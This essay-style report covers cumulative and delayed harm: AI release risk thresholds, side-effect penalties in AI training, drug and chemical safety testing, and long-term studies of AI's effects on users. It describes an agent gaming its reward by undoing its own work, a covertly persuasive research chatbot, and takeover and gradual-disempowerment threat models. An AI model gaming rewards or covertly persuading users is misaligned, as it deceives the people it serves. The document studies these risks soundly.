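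A limit on the risk each release adds can miss cumulative harm, because every release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose developers may release any model that adds no more than 0.25 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster. Ten models that each add 0.2 points all pass, and together they add 2 points. Keeping safeguards stronger than a competitor's doesn't prevent this, because two companies can take turns undercutting each other's old standard while each claims to be the safer one at the time.

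Marginal risk can also come out as zero for everyone. If two companies release equally dangerous models on the same day, each can truthfully argue that the danger would exist without its model. The same problem arises in Parfit's case of two people who shoot a third at the same moment.

Marginal risk is a reasonable guide to whether one company's restraint would achieve anything, but it can't show whether the total risk is acceptable. A framework that uses it should also report the total risk and keep a baseline from a fixed date. Companies revise these frameworks often, so a reviewer should compare the current version with the first one as well as the previous one.

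### Baselines for an AI's side effects

Researchers face a similar choice when they train an AI system to avoid unnecessary damage. A common method subtracts a penalty from the reward at each step:

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $d$ measures how far the new state is from a baseline state $s'$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares three baselines.

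- The *starting-state* baseline is the world as it was when the system began. It penalises every later change, even one the system didn't cause. In a simulated sushi restaurant, the system took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it.
- The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would be now if the system had never acted. This removes the reason to interfere with the customer, but it can reward the system for undoing its own work. In another simulation, the system earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. It then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the system had done nothing.
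- The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the world as it would be if the system had skipped only its latest action. Each action counts once, so the system gains nothing by putting the vase back.

The stepwise baseline has the same weakness as the 3% rule, because the reference moves forward at every step. Suppose the aquifer's pumps can stop at once and the penalty depends on the difference in water level. Unless the aquifer is nearly full, pumping 10 units in a day leaves it 10 units lower than not pumping that day. That difference is the same at 900 units as at 410, so if pumping is worth the penalty early on, it is still worth it just before the salt comes in. The inaction baseline reflects the drift, because the gap between the actual stock and a full aquifer grows from 2 units on day 1 to 600 on day 300.

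The stepwise baseline also misses delayed effects. If the system puts a vase on a moving belt, the vase is still intact at the next step. By the time it breaks, the new baseline also has the vase on the belt, so the system is not penalized. The remedy is to simulate the future from both the actual state and the baseline state, with the system taking no further action, and compare the results. Krakovna and colleagues call these simulations *inaction rollouts*.

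The length of the rollouts also matters. In earlier work, Turner and colleagues compared them at a single future time, which misses anything that happens later. If that time is 90 days ahead, the comparison misses the solvent, which takes 200 days to reach the aquifer's wells. Krakovna and colleagues compare the rollouts at every future step but discount later ones. With a discount of 1% a day, everything from day 200 onward gets 13% of the total weight, so the solvent has only a small effect on the result.

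Rollouts don't solve the problem of repeated pumping. In both simulations, the pumps stay off after today, so the aquifer refills. The difference between them includes salt only if today's pumping crosses the limit.

The measure of distance can fail as well. One simple measure depends only on whether the system can still get back to the baseline state. A single irreversible change brings the maximum penalty, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is the same as for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues prefer *relative reachability*, which measures how much harder it has become, on average, to reach each possible state. Combined with the stepwise baseline and rollouts, it avoided interference, undoing and indifference to the amount of damage in their small simulated worlds, though they don't present this as a complete solution.

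### A fixed reference, a total and a measured margin

The aquifer's operator can catch the drift by comparing each proposed cap with the cap at the last full review. The first raise, to 8.16 units, is 2% above the original and passes. The second would bring the total change to 4%, so it triggers a review. The reference cap should change only after a full review, and the reviewer should not be under pressure to approve more pumping.

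The reviewer must also check the new cap against the salt limit. If the reviewer only compares it with the last approved cap, the drift continues in larger steps.

A total-change trigger can still miss harm that builds up after the changes stop. A cap of 8.24 units needs no review because it is exactly 3% above the original, but the aquifer then loses 0.24 units a day and salt enters after nearly seven years. To catch this, the operator has to measure the remaining margin. The table shows what happens under the original schedule of 2% raises.

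| Quarter | Cap | Change from previous quarter | Change from original cap | Stock at end of quarter | Days left at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 8.16 | 2% | 2.0% | 985 | 3,659 |
| 4 | 8.49 | 2% | 6.1% | 911 | 1,044 |
| 6 | 8.83 | 2% | 10.4% | 776 | 451 |
| 8 | 9.19 | 2% | 14.9% | 576 | 147 |

The change from the previous quarter never triggers a warning. The number of days left falls quickly because the stock is shrinking while the rate of loss grows. If a review were required whenever fewer than 1,000 days were left, the operator would have to stop and reconsider at the start of the fifth quarter, with 911 units still in the ground.

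A measured margin helps only if the operator chose the right quantity to measure. NASA had a margin for the depth of O-ring erosion but no launch limit based on how cold the rings could get and still seal. A guarantee should therefore state the tested range of conditions for each way a system could fail. Operation outside that range should trigger a review even if every other margin looks healthy. Some quantities, such as people's gradual loss of influence over decisions they hand to AI, have no agreed unit, so the operator must first find something to measure.

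## Testing for harms that take years to appear

The aquifer's stock falls for months before salt enters, so an operator who measures it has time to react. But the solvent from the flushed tank takes 200 days to reach the wells, so an operator who tests the well water every day for 90 days gets accurate, clean results and no warning. Medicines and chemicals can also do harm long after a test has ended. Regulators have decades of experience deciding how long to test them, including some well-documented failures.

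### How much a clean result rules out

Drug regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States agree on common testing standards through a body now called the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995) gives the standard for drugs taken for more than six months for conditions that aren't life-threatening. Before approval, a company should normally have given the drug to about 1,500 people, including 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for a year.

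These numbers are based on a judgement that most side effects begin in the first few months. The regulators acknowledged that information about timing was incomplete and that some serious reactions might start only after six months, so they wanted 100 people treated for a full year. In the United States and Japan, companies must submit the one-year data before approval. In Europe, the 1995 text allowed them to submit it afterwards. In a review of 84 new medicines for long-term use, 17 fell short of the one-year minimum.

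If none of the 100 people has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. This follows from the *rule of three*, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. If each person has a probability $p$ of a reaction, all $n$ people escape it with probability $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this falls to 5%:

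$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 in the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If none of 1,500 people has a given reaction, the 95% upper limit on its rate is 3 in 1,500, or 1 in 500, so even the full programme can easily miss a reaction that affects one user in a thousand.

The 3% applies only to the year the test covered. If a drug does nothing for twelve months and then injures one user in ten, all 100 people finish the test unharmed and the calculation is still correct. Extending the claim to a second year requires assuming that the risk doesn't rise with time, and a one-year test provides no evidence for that.

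The rule also works only for reactions that rarely happen without the drug. Heart attacks happen without it too, so a trial has to test whether the drug makes them more common. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% a year, a trial needs about 2,300 people on the drug and another 2,300 on a placebo. Many of the longer studies that companies submit have no comparison group running alongside.

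### Cancers in the next generation

From 1940 to 1971, American doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. The National Cancer Institute's *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Exposure and Cancer* estimates that 5 to 10 million Americans were exposed, including both mothers and children. In 1951 and 1952, doctors ran a clinical trial to test whether high doses of DES, 11 to 12 grams over a pregnancy, improved the outcome. Studies in the 1950s showed that the drug didn't work. A trial can test whether DES works by following women until they give birth, but the worst harm took another 15 to 20 years to appear.

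IARC's *Diethylstilbestrol* (2012), a review by the World Health Organization's cancer agency, describes how doctors linked diethylstilbestrol (DES) taken in pregnancy to cancer in daughters. In 1970, doctors reported seven women aged 15 to 22 with a vaginal cancer that is very rare at that age. A year later, researchers compared eight patients with 32 women who didn't have the cancer, four for each patient. The mothers of seven patients had taken DES, and none of the other 32 mothers had. In seven of the eight groups of five, then, the patient was the only woman who had been exposed. If DES had nothing to do with the cancer, the exposed woman would be the patient in all seven groups about once in 78,000 tries. Before the end of 1971, the US Food and Drug Administration warned doctors not to prescribe DES in pregnancy.

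Working backward from the disease required only 40 people. About 1.6 in 1,000 exposed daughters develop the cancer by age 39, so researchers starting with the drug would have had to treat about 3,750 pregnant women and follow all their daughters for 39 years to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case.

The backward method worked because the cancer is so rare in young women that seven cases stood out. Late effects on common diseases are much harder to establish. American studies in 2006 and 2011 found that DES daughters had about twice the usual risk of breast cancer after age 40. A follow-up in 2019 found that the extra risk had shrunk, and a European study in 2010 found no extra risk.

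Asbestos can take even longer to cause cancer. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen, usually appears 20 to 50 years after someone first breathes in the fibres. In 1964, Irving Selikoff and colleagues reported on 632 insulation workers who had entered the trade before 1943. Cancer of the lung or its lining had killed 45 of them by the end of 1962, compared with about 7 expected from ordinary death rates. A careful ten-year study of new recruits could have found almost no sign of this harm. Because of the delay, people who worked with asbestos just before a ban can still fall ill decades after it.

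### Rofecoxib and the disputed 18 months

Merck sold rofecoxib (Vioxx) as a painkiller that was easier on the stomach than older drugs. The VIGOR trial compared it with one of those drugs, naproxen, in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis, for a median of nine months. GPnotebook's *VIGOR study* gives the results per 100 patient-years (for example, 100 people followed for a year each). Patients on rofecoxib had 2.1 serious stomach or gut problems, compared with 4.5 on naproxen, but 1.67 serious clotting events, such as heart attacks, compared with 0.70.

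Without a placebo group, the VIGOR trial couldn't show whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004) recounts that the second explanation prevailed at first. Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), editors of the journal that had published VIGOR, later wrote in *Expression of Concern* that the report contained inaccurate data, which affected some of its conclusions.

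A second trial, APPROVe, did have a placebo group. It tested whether three years of rofecoxib would stop bowel polyps from coming back. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, in *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial*, reported clotting events in 46 of 1,287 patients on the drug and 26 of 1,299 on placebo, so the rate was nearly twice as high on the drug. Merck withdrew rofecoxib in September 2004. The paper also reported that the two groups had similar rates for the first 18 months. If so, people who had taken the drug for less time than that faced little added risk.

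That statement relied on the wrong statistical test. The researchers had planned a test that used the logarithm of time but ran one that used time itself, HealthDay reported when the journal corrected the article in June 2006. The journal's statistical consultant concluded that the data didn't show that shorter courses were safe (Physician's First Watch, 2006), but Merck stood by the 18-month figure.

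The trial's final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), added at least a year of follow-up after treatment for most patients. By then, 59 people in the rofecoxib group and 34 in the placebo group had suffered a heart attack or stroke or died of a related or unknown cause. The ratio between the groups didn't change much over time, which fits a risk that starts early. The researchers, quoted by MDedge, cautioned that the numbers were too small to show exactly when the risk begins and ends.

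A risk that is constant from the first day can easily look delayed. At the overall rates in APPROVe, about 10 events would occur on the drug and 5 on placebo in the first six months. With numbers that small, about one trial in seven would show no excess by then. Rofecoxib is therefore better evidence that harm can take a long time to detect than that it takes a long time to develop, and a larger trial might have settled the matter sooner than a longer one.

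Taken together, Merck's smaller trials of rofecoxib showed early signs of its risk. Joseph Ross and colleagues pooled all 30 of the company's placebo-controlled trials, with 20,152 participants. By June 2001, people on rofecoxib had 35% more deaths and clotting events than people on placebo, a difference of borderline statistical significance. By April 2002 the excess was 39% and the evidence was stronger. MDedge's *Was Rofecoxib CV Risk Evident in 2001?* reports that the unpublished data came out only through lawsuits and that Merck rejected the analysis. Most of these trials were too small to show the risk alone, so detecting it while the drug was still on sale required pooling them.

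### What turns up after approval

Safety problems often emerge after a drug reaches the market. Downing and colleagues followed the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Fricker reports that they counted 123 later safety events, including 3 withdrawals and 61 boxed warnings, the most prominent kind on a US drug label. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) examines cancer drugs that the FDA approved early on preliminary evidence of benefit. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* covers drugs for rare diseases, and *New Serious Safety Warnings for Targeted Anticancer Agents* covers cancer drugs aimed at particular molecules.

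| Drugs | Event counted | Share affected | Time from approval to first event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 222 new drugs, 2001–2010 | Withdrawal, boxed warning or safety announcement | 31% within 10 years | Median 4.2 years |
| 52 cancer drugs approved early, 2011–2020 | The same, plus ordinary new warnings | 69% | Median 2.2 years |
| 214 rare-disease drugs, 1999–2018 | Boxed warning or suspension | 14% | Average 4.0 years |
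| 37 targeted cancer drugs | New boxed warning | 38% | Seldom after 5 years |

The 69% figure includes many minor warnings, so it isn't directly comparable to the 14% figure, which includes only serious ones. Some problems take much longer to appear than these averages suggest. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an older estimate that a drug has a 20% chance of a new boxed warning or a withdrawal within 25 years. Only half of the new boxed warnings came in the first seven years.

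Besides latency, these times include how long it takes for enough people to use a drug, for doctors to notice a pattern and for the FDA to act. A reaction that begins within a week but affects one user in 10,000 can take years to appear on the label.

A drug with no recorded safety problems may not have been studied closely enough to find them. In the study by Mooghali and colleagues, 13 of the 52 drugs had safety analyses built into the follow-up trials required for early approval. Of these 13, 12 later had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. Closer monitoring may explain the difference, or the FDA may have asked for more safety data on drugs it was already worried about.

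Counting drugs that leave the market is a poor alternative measure. *US postmarketed drug removals* (Bindel and Seifert, 2026) lists 166 removals between 1955 and 2026. The FDA withdrew 78 of these drugs, and manufacturers discontinued the other 88, often for commercial reasons.

### Two-year studies in rats and mice

Laboratories can't give people a suspected carcinogen for decades to see whether it causes cancer, so they give it to rats or mice for up to two years, which is most of the animals' natural lives. A standard study has at least 50 males and 50 females at each of three doses, plus an untreated group. Dosing starts when the animals are young, and pathologists examine their tissues for tumours.

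Groups of 50 animals can reveal only large risks. By the rule of three, a group with no tumours could still have a true rate of 6%, while regulators often aim for an extra lifetime risk below 1 in 100,000. Detecting a risk that small would take about 300,000 animals per group. Laboratories therefore use doses far above what people encounter, and regulators commonly assume that risk falls in proportion to dose. If one dose gives tumours to half the animals, a fifty-thousandth of that dose has an estimated risk of 1 in 100,000. This estimate depends heavily on the doses a laboratory picks. The FDA's *S1C(R2) Dose Selection for Carcinogenicity Studies* (2008) gives guidance on choosing them.

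Such a study can miss tumours that would have appeared only in very old animals. Because dosing normally starts after weaning, it also misses the effects of exposure before birth, which is how DES harmed the daughters. It can also overstate the risk, because high doses can damage tissue in ways that lead to tumours but never happen at ordinary doses. Each study normally tests one chemical, although people encounter many together.

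### Eight doses with no visible effect

In *Something from "nothing"*, Silva and colleagues (2002) tested a mixture of eight chemicals that weakly imitate oestrogen, including bisphenol A from plastics and genistein, which occurs in soya. They first measured each chemical's effect in a standard laboratory test that uses genetically modified yeast to detect oestrogen-like activity. Then they combined the chemicals, each well below the highest concentration that had shown no effect by itself, and set the proportions by potency so that no single chemical would dominate. The mixture produced a substantial response.

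The size of the response matched *concentration addition*, which treats the chemicals as if they were stronger and weaker versions of the same substance and adds up their doses. Adding up their separate effects gave a much lower prediction. An invented dose-response curve shows why. Let $d$ be the dose as a fraction of the dose that gives half the maximum effect, and let

$$\text{effect} = \frac{d^2}{1+d^2}.$$

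A dose of 0.1 has an effect of 1%, too small to notice in most experiments. Eight such doses add up to 0.8, which has an effect of 39%. Adding the eight effects gives only 8%, and treating them as independent chances, with the formula $1-(1-e)^N$ used earlier for repeated small risks, gives slightly less.

Live animals can respond in the same way. *Accurate Prediction of the Response of Freshwater Fish* reports that a mixture of oestrogenic chemicals produced an effect of more than 50% in fish, at concentrations where each chemical alone had no measurable effect. The evidence is strongest for chemicals that act through the same mechanism. Researchers know less about mixtures of chemicals that act through different mechanisms, and in some experiments the chemicals weakened each other's effects. For chemicals that act alike, a regulator should limit the combined dose, because the mixture can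 do harm even when each chemical is within its own limit.

### Dividing a lifetime dose by the days of use

The European Medicines Agency's *ICH M7(R2) Guideline on assessment and control of DNA reactive (mutagenic) impurities* starts from a total. It covers traces of DNA-damaging chemicals that manufacturing can leave in a medicine. The standard limit for an impurity with no cancer data is 1.5 micrograms a day, which should keep the extra lifetime risk of cancer below 1 in 100,000. Over 70 years, this comes to

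$$1.5\ \mu\text{g} \times 25{,}550 \text{ days} \approx 38.3 \text{ mg}.$$

If risk depends on the total dose, a patient who takes the medicine for a shorter time can safely take more each day. The last column gives the total dose for a patient who takes the limit every day for the longest time in the category.

| Length of treatment | Daily limit | Total at the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 1 month | 120 µg | 3.6 mg |
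| 1 to 12 months | 20 µg | 7.3 mg |
| 1 to 10 years | 10 µg | 36.5 mg |
| More than 10 years | 1.5 µg | 38.3 mg over 70 years |

A one-month course uses less than a tenth of the lifetime total, which leaves room for other courses later. If patients don't take a medicine every day, only the days they take it count. A weekly drug taken for two years has 104 doses, so the limit is 20 micrograms per dose.

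The 38-milligram total applies to one impurity in one medicine, and nobody keeps a total for each patient. A medicine with two impurities can contain 1.5 micrograms of each. With three or more, a combined limit of 5 micrograms applies to long-term use, but it makes no difference until there is a fourth, because three impurities at their separate limits add up to only 4.5. The combined limit also leaves out chemicals that form as the finished medicine breaks down. A patient on several long-term medicines could therefore receive a few times 38 milligrams without any company breaking a rule. That is tolerable because a few times 1 in 100,000 is still a very small risk, but it wouldn't be if the limit were close to a harmful dose.

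The calculation also assumes that the timing of a dose doesn't matter. DES is a counterexample. IARC cites a study in which the daughters' risk of the rare cancer depended on how early in pregnancy their exposure began, but not on how much DES their mothers took. Preventing a harm like that requires a ban on exposure during the sensitive weeks, however small the lifetime dose.

### Ways to find late harm sooner

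A trial's length and its size aren't interchangeable. A thousand people followed for one year and a hundred followed for ten both give 1,000 patient-years. The larger trial is better at detecting a rare harm that starts early, but only the longer one can detect a harm that starts in year five. Even if the longer trial finds no harm, the rate over the decade could still be 3%. Few drugs justify a ten-year trial, so regulators need criteria for choosing the ones that do. The European Medicines Agency's guideline calls for larger or longer studies when animal tests, similar drugs or the way the drug behaves in the body suggest that the drug might cause late harm.

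An early marker can shorten the wait. If the aquifer's operator drills a monitoring well a fifth of the way from the tank to the pumps, the solvent should arrive there after about 40 days, within the 90-day test. DES had such a marker in adenosis, a usually harmless change in the lining of the vagina that sometimes precedes the cancer. Adenosis affected about 34% of exposed daughters identified from medical records and under 4% of other women. Examining 50 young women from each group would have revealed about 17 cases among the exposed daughters and 2 or fewer among the others.

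But only about one in 200 daughters with adenosis would develop the cancer, so the marker shows that the drug affects the tissue but not how much harm will follow. It also helps only if someone checks for it, and the daughters weren't the patients in the 1951 trial.

*Staged approval* lets patients have a drug while testing continues. Under the FDA's accelerated pathway, a drug for a serious condition can go on sale once it improves a marker such as tumour size, and the company must then confirm that patients benefit. Of the 52 cancer drugs in the study by Mooghali and colleagues, the first approved use was converted to ordinary approval for 33, withdrawn for 11, and still pending for 8. This arrangement is designed mainly to resolve doubts about benefit, so the follow-up trial can also miss late harm unless it examines safety.

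The FDA can also order studies after ordinary approval. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* describes how the agency has come to rely more on evidence gathered after approval, while faster pathways often allow approval after fewer and shorter trials. The safety case therefore depends more on the later studies, but a company has less reason to finish them quickly once its drug is on sale.

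Detecting harm that takes decades to appear requires records of who was exposed. Researchers followed women from the 1951 trial for many years and found a modest increase in breast cancer among the mothers who had taken DES. The pregnancy problems that led other doctors to prescribe DES are unlikely to explain the increase, because these women took it as part of a trial. The National Cancer Institute has followed more than 21,000 mothers, daughters and sons since 1992, and a separate registry collects cases of the rare cancer worldwide.

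Most other families can no longer find out whether they were exposed, because their doctors have retired or died and the records are gone. Even the US military keeps medical records for only 25 years, and the youngest DES daughters are now over 50. An organisation that wants to detect harm after 30 years has to keep exposure records for longer than that.

### When waiting costs more than it saves

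Longer testing also does harm if it keeps a useful drug from patients. Let $b$ be the number of deaths the drug would prevent each year, $T$ the extra years of testing, $q$ the chance of a late harm that the extra testing would reveal, and $H$ the number of deaths it would otherwise cause before anyone noticed. Counting only deaths, waiting is worthwhile if

$$qH > bT.$$

Suppose a drug would prevent 1,000 deaths a year but has a 10% chance of a hidden harm that would kill 5,000 people. Three more years of testing would lead to 3,000 deaths that the drug could have prevented, while the hidden harm would cause 500 deaths on average, so patients should get the drug now. For a painkiller with the same risk that prevents only 20 more deaths a year than its alternatives, the same delay would lead to 60 deaths, so the extra testing is justified.

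ICH E1 covers only drugs for conditions that aren't life-threatening, and it says larger studies may be needed when a drug's benefit is small or when many healthy people will take it to prevent disease in a few. Rofecoxib was a plausible candidate for more testing because other painkillers were available and the VIGOR trial had already shown about one extra clotting event for every two or three stomach and gut problems avoided.

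Recent US changes may make delayed harm easier to detect in some cases and harder in others. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance under which a company seeking accelerated approval should generally have its confirmatory trial under way before the drug is approved. In April 2025, it announced a plan to phase out required animal tests for monoclonal antibodies, a large class of drugs, in favour of computer models and tests on human cells. These methods may predict some reactions better than animal tests do, but a short test on cells can't directly show an effect that takes years to develop in a whole body.

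Monitoring after approval lowers $H$ without making patients wait, so it is the better choice for most valuable drugs. It works badly when latency is long and the damage is permanent. If 100,000 people a year start using a product whose harm takes 15 years to appear, 1.5 million will have been exposed by the time the first cases appear. Even a perfect DES registry, started in 1940, would have recorded little harm until the oldest daughters approached their teens in the early 1950s. When harm is this delayed and permanent, the regulator can still limit how many people use the product during the first years. With 2,000 new users a year instead of 100,000, 30,000 people would be exposed before the first cases appeared.

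## Measuring slow effects of AI on people and institutions

Tests run before an AI model's release measure the model's behavior, so they can't show how a year of using it changes a doctor's skills or a lonely person's friendships. Researchers have started to look for such changes by following users for weeks or months.

### Doctors' skills with the AI switched off

Some clinics use AI that marks possible polyps in the video during a colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Zhou (2025) reports in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the share of examinations in which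 the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. With 1,443 examinations, the true fall could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The before-and-after comparison wasn't randomised, so something else may have changed, and the study doesn't report how long the doctors spent looking. The share of women among the patients fell from 62% before AI was introduced to 55% after, but that should have raised the detection rate, since men have more adenomas. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

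In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 Norwegian doctors work without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of the doctors' 5,013 examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
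| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. But the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one, so the result is less reassuring than it seems. The Polish doctors were also tested while they were still using the AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using the AI.

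A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline in doctors' detection without AI, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called reassuring. But doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. That study compared two periods, so it can't show whether the loss grows with longer use.

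### Chatbots, loneliness and dependence

One of the longest randomised trials of a companion chatbot lasted five months. Lu and Guo assigned 120 Chinese students with severe loneliness either to use the chatbot Replika on a set plan or to receive the usual support, such as counselling. Hedrih (2025), in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, reports that the Replika group was less lonely after one, three and five months. The students probably knew which treatment the researchers were testing, and this could have influenced their answers.

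A much larger trial found the opposite. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked one group of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while another group carried on as usual. The AI group became lonelier and less satisfied with life than the other group, and ate more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that those who talked to the AI enjoyed it.

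Both results could be right, since a structured plan may help severely lonely students even if daily chats take other adults away from their friends. Neither trial supports judging a chatbot by how people feel straight after a conversation. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which students were in a less negative mood after chatting with a bot than after writing in a journal, but only those who had texted another student were less lonely at the end.

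The best evidence on change over time comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activations to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. On a 100-point scale, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Sadness when conversations ended rose by about 2 points a week, and faster with the warm versions.

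People liked the warm models less over time but became more attached to them, a combination that can lead to dependence. The month of conversations did not detectably improve their mental or social health. However, most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. It would take a longer trial to tell whether attachment keeps growing or participants were reacting to the end of the study.

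It is harder to tell whether heavy use causes harm when people choose how much to use a chatbot. In a four-week trial with 981 people, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) found that the assigned type of chatbot made little difference, but the people who used it most had worse outcomes. Loneliness may have caused the heavy use. A 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, found signs that each may lead to the other. More chatbot use predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation, but not on a broader measure of social connection. Feeling less connected on that broader measure predicted more chatbot use later.

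Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and continued use was associated with lower well-being, but the links were very small. The follow-up survey measured chatbot use and time spent with other people at the same time, so it can't show which changed first.

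### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it. The chatbot behaved normally for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's version argued against each user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Other users kept the ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

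If support for a basic income of $1,500 a month is treated as a vote, the covert campaign moved opinion by 1 percentage point and the single open conversation moved it by 21. The 1-point shift is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, although a more sensitive three-question scale showed a small effect from the covert campaign.

The effect didn't accumulate. Weekly surveys showed no growth, and users whose habits led to more than twice as many persuasive conversations moved no further than the rest. The effect looked largest among people whose last conversation where the subject could come up was within a day of the final survey. That comparison was unplanned and doesn't prove a cause, but we would expect this pattern if the influence fades. Fading limits how large a repeated effect can grow. If each message moves someone by 1 unit and half of the accumulated effect fades before the next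 message, the total never exceeds 2 units, however long the campaign lasts.

Exposure was also low. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was supposed to persuade never saw the subject. A chatbot that raised the subject more often might have a larger effect, but users already rated this one as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Effects can last longer when people discuss a subject. In a side experiment, a conversation favourable to social media shifted views by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* similarly found that AI conversations lowered people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days.

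### From small harms to catastrophe

Some researchers argue that many limited harms could together lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts *decisive* risk, where one abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI causes the catastrophe, with *accumulative* risk:

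1. AI causes many limited disruptions, such as manipulation, security breaches and lost jobs.
2. These interact and weaken the institutions that help society recover from shocks.
3. Once the institutions are weak enough, a modest shock can set off failures that spread from one to another.
4. The result could be an irreversible collapse, even though no single disruption threatened humanity.

Resilience can be depleted gradually, like the water in an aquifer, but there is no agreed way to measure it. Kasirzadeh leaves it to other work to determine where the critical thresholds are.

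Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slide that needs no final shock and no AI that disobeys its instructions:

1. The economy, culture and governments serve people fairly well, but not automatically.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
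3. If AI replaces that work, people lose influence of both kinds. Strikes no longer stop production, for example.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue them more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so lost influence over one makes the others harder to defend.
6. If this goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or change course, and may not even be able to meet their basic needs.

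Each step can be reasonable for whoever takes it. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose customers to a faster competitor that lets AI decide, so it hands over decisions too.

### Would people stop it?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both arguments include only feedback that makes matters worse. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, so the path could branch or reverse. This is a good objection to treating the slide as the natural course of events, though it is less fair if it means that nobody considered resistance. Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation and taxes on AI revenue, but expect them to serve mostly as stopgaps, because countries that limit AI may fall behind those that don't. Resistance also has to come while people still have leverage, just as pumping from the aquifer has to start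 slowing before the water gets too low.

Another objection is that institutions check each other, so a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Their reply may overstate how much democracy depends on taxing people's work. Norway has drawn a large share of its revenue from oil for decades and remains a democracy. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and its economy still needs its workers.

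Labour's share of US national income has stayed near 60% for over a century. A lasting fall would support the argument if governments then paid less attention to voters, and count against it if voters still won the policies they wanted. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, but a company that delegates a decision may still be able to take it back. A more direct test is how often, and how quickly, institutions take decisions back after poor results.

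The user studies address small parts of this. The covert persuasion trial is mild evidence against hidden influence causing a quick decline. The Polish result, if it holds up, suggests one way it could become harder for people to take work back from AI.

### What an evaluator can do

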